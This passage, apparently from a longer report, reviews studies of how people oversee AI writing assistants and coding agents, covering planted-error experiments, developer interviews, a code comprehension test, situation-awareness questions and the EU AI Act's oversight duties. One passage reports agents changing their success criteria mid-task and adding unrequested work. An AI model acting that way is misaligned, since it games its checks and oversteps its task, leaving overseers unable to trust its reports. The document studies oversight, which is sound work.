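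Half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant worked, including how a language model generates suggestions and how the software filters them. In the terms used earlier for the Ford driver, the short video taught a functional model and the long one added a structural model.

The long video did improve understanding. On a seven-question test, the median score was 6 in the group that watched it and 5 in the other group. For example, 79% of the first group knew that the software filters the suggestions, compared with 21% of the second.

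But the group with the better understanding wrote letters with significantly more errors, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly. They also accepted about 11 suggestions with planted mistakes per 1,000 words, compared with 6 in the other group. These made up 23% of the suggestions they accepted, compared with 15% in the other group, though the difference in percentages could be due to chance. Someone choosing suggestions at random would have had about 40%, so both groups avoided many of the mistakes.

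Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made people trust the assistant too much. The group that received it rated the assistant as easier to use, at 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.9, but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of ratings they compared. This group also tended to disagree that the suggestions were free of errors, rating that statement 2.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 in the other group. The researchers also suggest that these participants may have paid more attention to what a suggestion said than to its spelling.

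The video's content may be a better explanation. The researchers had added the mistakes, so an account of how the assistant normally works didn't help participants find them. Learning that software filters the suggestions could even have made people expect fewer mistakes, although the filter only removed duplicates and blocked content. Kieras and Bovair's explanation of the phaser bank improved performance because people could use it to work out what to do. The explanation of the writing assistant was accurate, but participants couldn't use it to work out which suggestions to check.

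The explanation may also have made no difference. In a pilot with eight people, the result was reversed, with mistakes in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who got the explanation and 22% of those accepted by the others. In the main study, native English speakers made up 42% of the group that got the explanation and 67% of the other group. When Rismani and colleagues took native language into account, the difference in accepted mistakes per word was no longer significant (p = 0.07). The study is therefore weak evidence that explaining a system makes people careless, but better evidence that a higher score on a test of how a system works doesn't guarantee that people will catch its mistakes.

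### What developers watch and what they skip

Developers read a suggested sentence before accepting it, but a coding agent may change dozens of files before they look at anything. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee such agents. The developers described setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result.

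Most of the developers never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who did usually skimmed it. Some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues think the developers watched so little because they had broken their work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents have since taken on much longer tasks. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers.

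When developers reviewed the results, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

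Some developers took shortcuts, but one approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Others found that they no longer knew the code well when they hadn't written it themselves, and one of them needed a lot of time just to change the size of some text.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers supervise agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they worked. Many distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it. While waiting, some started another agent on a different task, and one said they might do other work or watch YouTube. Drivers of highly automated cars similarly used a DVD player, but waiting can be sensible for a developer, who can usually inspect the code before anyone uses it.

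Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026. Developers wrote about agents that changed the success criteria along the way or added work nobody had asked for. Some developers kept up with the agent by reading the code and questioning it while it ran, or by writing the hardest parts themselves. Others put more effort into the plan, and one reported leaving agents to run for days. The researchers chose discussions that covered supervision in detail, so these accounts don't show how common the practices are.

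*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 21 people who use coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that get past review, and 12 about losing their understanding of their code, which is similar to Bainbridge's worry about plant operators losing their skills. Eleven wanted the agent to check in with them at important milestones. However, none of these interviews, observations and surveys tested what developers actually knew.

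### A test on code written by an agent

Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) did test this in *Vibe-GUIDE*. They asked 16 developers to use an agent to add features to Python-Markdown, a program that converts plain text into web pages. The developers had three 15-minute tasks, each building on the last. Half could only chat with the agent. The others also had a map of the project that showed its main parts, how they were connected and which ones the agent had just changed.

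All 16 developers completed all three tasks, and their code passed every automated test. They then answered written questions about how the code worked. They could still look through it, but they couldn't ask the agent about it. On the questions about features the agent had just built for them, the median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it.

The result is a good reason to distrust the shortcut of using passing tests to measure understanding, because they can show that code does what the tests check but very little about whether the developer understands it. The developers seemed aware that their understanding was limited. They rated it at about 3.5 out of 7, whereas the new cruise control owners were confident of many wrong answers. However, the developers gave these ratings while being tested, which may have alerted them to what they didn't know.

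The study can't show that using an agent reduced the developers' understanding, because nobody wrote the features by hand for comparison. The developers also spent only 45 minutes on the tasks, which is a short time to get to know a project. Only an AI model marked the answers. Three separate runs of the model agreed on 354 of 368 decisions, which shows that its marking was consistent but not that it was correct.

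The map may have changed what people learned. Both groups earned 44 points in total for the features they had built. The group with the map earned 37 of these for knowing how parts of the program were related and 7 for knowing where something was in the code. The group without it earned 27 and 17. A total score would not show this difference, although with eight people in each group it could be due to chance.

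### Questions for someone supervising an agent

Chou and colleagues tested knowledge of the finished code. A test of situation awareness would ask about the agent's work while it is still going on. The following illustration is not from any study. Suppose a developer has asked an agent to add discount codes to an online shop. The researcher pauses the agent, hides the screen and asks some of these questions:

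| Level | Question | How to find the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has the agent changed any files outside the checkout code? | Check the agent's log |
| 1 | Has it run the tests since its last change? | Check the log |
| 2 | One test is failing. Did the agent's changes cause this? | Run the test on the earlier version |
| 2 | Is the agent still following the plan you approved? | Have an experienced developer compare the log with the plan |
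| 3 | If you do nothing, will it ask you before changing the customer database? | Let the agent continue |
| 3 | If you accept the changes now, will customers still be able to pay without a code? | Try it |

The question about the database is the hardest to mark, because an agent may not do the same thing twice. The researcher could run 20 copies of the agent from the same point. If 18 ask for permission, the researcher can reasonably mark "yes" as correct. If only 11 do, it would be better to ask the developer how likely the agent is to request permission. The copies would need to run in a simulated shop, because otherwise each one might email the real customers.

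Endsley recommends random freezes, but a developer who is deliberately waiting would do badly on Level 1 questions, and this may be harmless if the developer reviews everything later. It would be more useful to ask questions when the agent requests permission or just before the developer accepts its work. Some random freezes would still be worthwhile, because an agent can do damage between these points and developers might prepare for questions that always come at the same points.

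### Inferring awareness without questions

Questions interrupt people, so a system that could infer what they know by watching them would be useful. Chou and colleagues' records show what this might look like for developers. After 19 requests by developers who had the map, it updated to show which parts of the project had changed. In 9 of these cases, the developer used the map to look at an affected part before making another request, though the recorded clicks don't show whether they understood the change. In the other 10, the developer may have ignored the change or read the code elsewhere.

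Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, tried to infer what a person knows about the objects in a house. In their simulation, someone comes home to find that most of the objects have moved, and walks through the rooms while a robot follows. The robot does the following:

1. It uses its camera to keep its own map of where the objects are.
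2. It estimates where the person is and which way the person's body is facing.
3. It works out which objects would be in view, taking account of walls, and assumes that the person has seen them.
4. If it loses sight of the person, it estimates the route taken and adds the objects that would have been visible along the way.

This estimate covers only Level 1 awareness. The robot's estimates of where the person believed each object to be were off by about 36 centimetres on average, partly because of flaws in the simulator. In a demonstration, the robot then used a language model to choose which moved objects to mention to someone about to cook or clean. With the researchers' preferred instructions, 77% of the objects it chose were relevant, but it left out 59% of the relevant ones.

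The simulated person, however, noticed everything in view and updated beliefs by the same rule as the robot, so the experiment shows that a robot can work out what was visible. Working out what a real person noticed is harder, since people can miss what is in front of them, as some of Sarter and Woods's pilots did when they looked straight at a display and missed a change. Kolb and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, but they did not measure its accuracy against anyone's actual beliefs. They point out that researchers still need data on what people in homes and workplaces are aware of.

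A robot needs its own model of the situation to judge what a person knows, and Endsley's three levels can describe that model too. For a robot helping a cook, Level 1 would be detecting where the frying pan is. Level 2 would be inferring that the cook needs the pan and hasn't seen that it moved, and Level 3 would be predicting that the cook will open the wrong cupboard. If researchers defined the three levels for an AI teammate too, they could ask the person and the machine the same questions. If the answers differed, at least one would be wrong. But the robot's information doesn't help the cook until the robot passes it on.

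### What the EU AI Act asks overseers to understand

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. A coding agent is not high-risk just because it writes software.

People responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, which calls for a good mental model. They must also be able to monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance, which calls for situation awareness. The system's design must also let them interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the danger of over-relying on it, and override or stop it.

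These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 doesn't specify how to test whether overseers understand a system, or how much they must understand. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the law to conflict with the shortcuts that developers use to save time. A company might try to comply by explaining how its system works and giving staff a quiz. In Rismani and colleagues' study, people who did better on such a quiz caught no more of the assistant's mistakes than those who did worse. A company would learn more by planting realistic errors in the system's output and counting how many its overseers find.
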